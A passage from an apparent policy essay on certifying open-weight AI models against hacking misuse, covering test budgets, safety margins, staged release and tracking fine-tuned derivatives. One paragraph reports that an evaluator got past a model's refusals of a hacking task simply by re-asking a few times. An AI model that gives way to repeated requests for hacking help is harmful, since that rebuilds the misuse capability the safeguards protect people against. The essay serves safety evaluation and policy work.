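A claim that has to last five years needs a much stronger basis than one that has to last a year. Suppose new methods or tools could overturn the claim at any time, at a constant rate. For the claim to have a 90% chance of surviving, that rate must be below about 10.5% a year (−ln 0.9) if it has to last one year, and below about 2.1% a year if it has to last five.

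The assessor therefore has to test the model in the form its most capable users will have, as the Code already expects. AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its testing. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times. AISI still thinks it slightly underestimated what the open models can do, because it made no special effort to improve their performance.

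Test budgets also need a margin. If the cost of running a given model halved every year (an illustrative rate), an attacker who can afford AISI's cap of 100 million tokens today could afford 800 million after three years. A three-year claim would therefore call for a test with 800 million tokens.

Developers can calculate the effect of a safety margin in advance. Suppose a scheme refuses any model whose hacking horizon is above a quarter of the dangerous level, to allow for later fine-tuning and tools. At AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, open models would start to fail the test about nine months sooner than without the margin. A small model far below the limit would still pass easily. For a model near the limit, it would make sense for the developer to keep the weights private and offer the model as a hosted service, where an expiry date still works.

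No government appears to require such a test for open models in general. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models' hacking abilities does not so far cover open models. If the strictest scheme applied only in Europe, a developer could publish the weights from another country, and Europeans could still download them.

### Staged release and watching the derivatives

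A developer can offer a model through its own service before publishing the weights. This lets it see how people misuse the model, improve the safeguards and, if necessary, cancel the weight release. But outside testing can easily come too late to inform that decision, as with Kimi K3. In July 2026, AISI said it would test the model once Moonshot had published the weights, which it expected at the end of the month. By then, a bad result could no longer stop the release. AISI may have waited because it didn't test the other open models through developers' own services. Moonshot could have made earlier testing possible by giving assessors the weights before release.

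If every open-weight developer accepted a three-month audit before publication, a four-month lag behind closed models would grow to about seven months. Developers who compete on nearly matching closed models would resist, and one that refused would gain a lead over the rest. But defenders would have the extra months, and AISI describes the lag as their time to prepare.

After a model is published, someone can still monitor its derivatives, but there are too many to check them all. At ten minutes each, the new Qwen derivatives alone would take more than 30 hours of work a day. However, the 200 most popular models account for 49.6% of all downloads, according to Hugging Face's spring 2026 report on open models. A certifier or host could therefore test the few hundred most popular derivatives of a certified model, and warn users or remove the listing when one has lost the original's safeguards.

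Searching public sites for copies of a model would protect people who use a bad copy in good faith. It would find few of the copies that attackers make for themselves, since attackers have no reason to post them. Public copies can also be hard to trace because Lambert and Brand identify derivatives by a tag naming the parent model, which an uploader could leave out. Compressing a model changes its hash, so a search for the certified file's hash would miss compressed versions.

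A certificate for open weights should therefore be worded differently from one for a service. It should name the exact files, state that it covers no fine-tuned or compressed version, and say how long the assessors expect their conclusions about misuse to hold. The public register should keep the entry after the certificate expires and add any serious weakness found since. Someone who finds the files in 2031 will get no deprecation notice, and the register may be their only source of information about the model's weaknesses.
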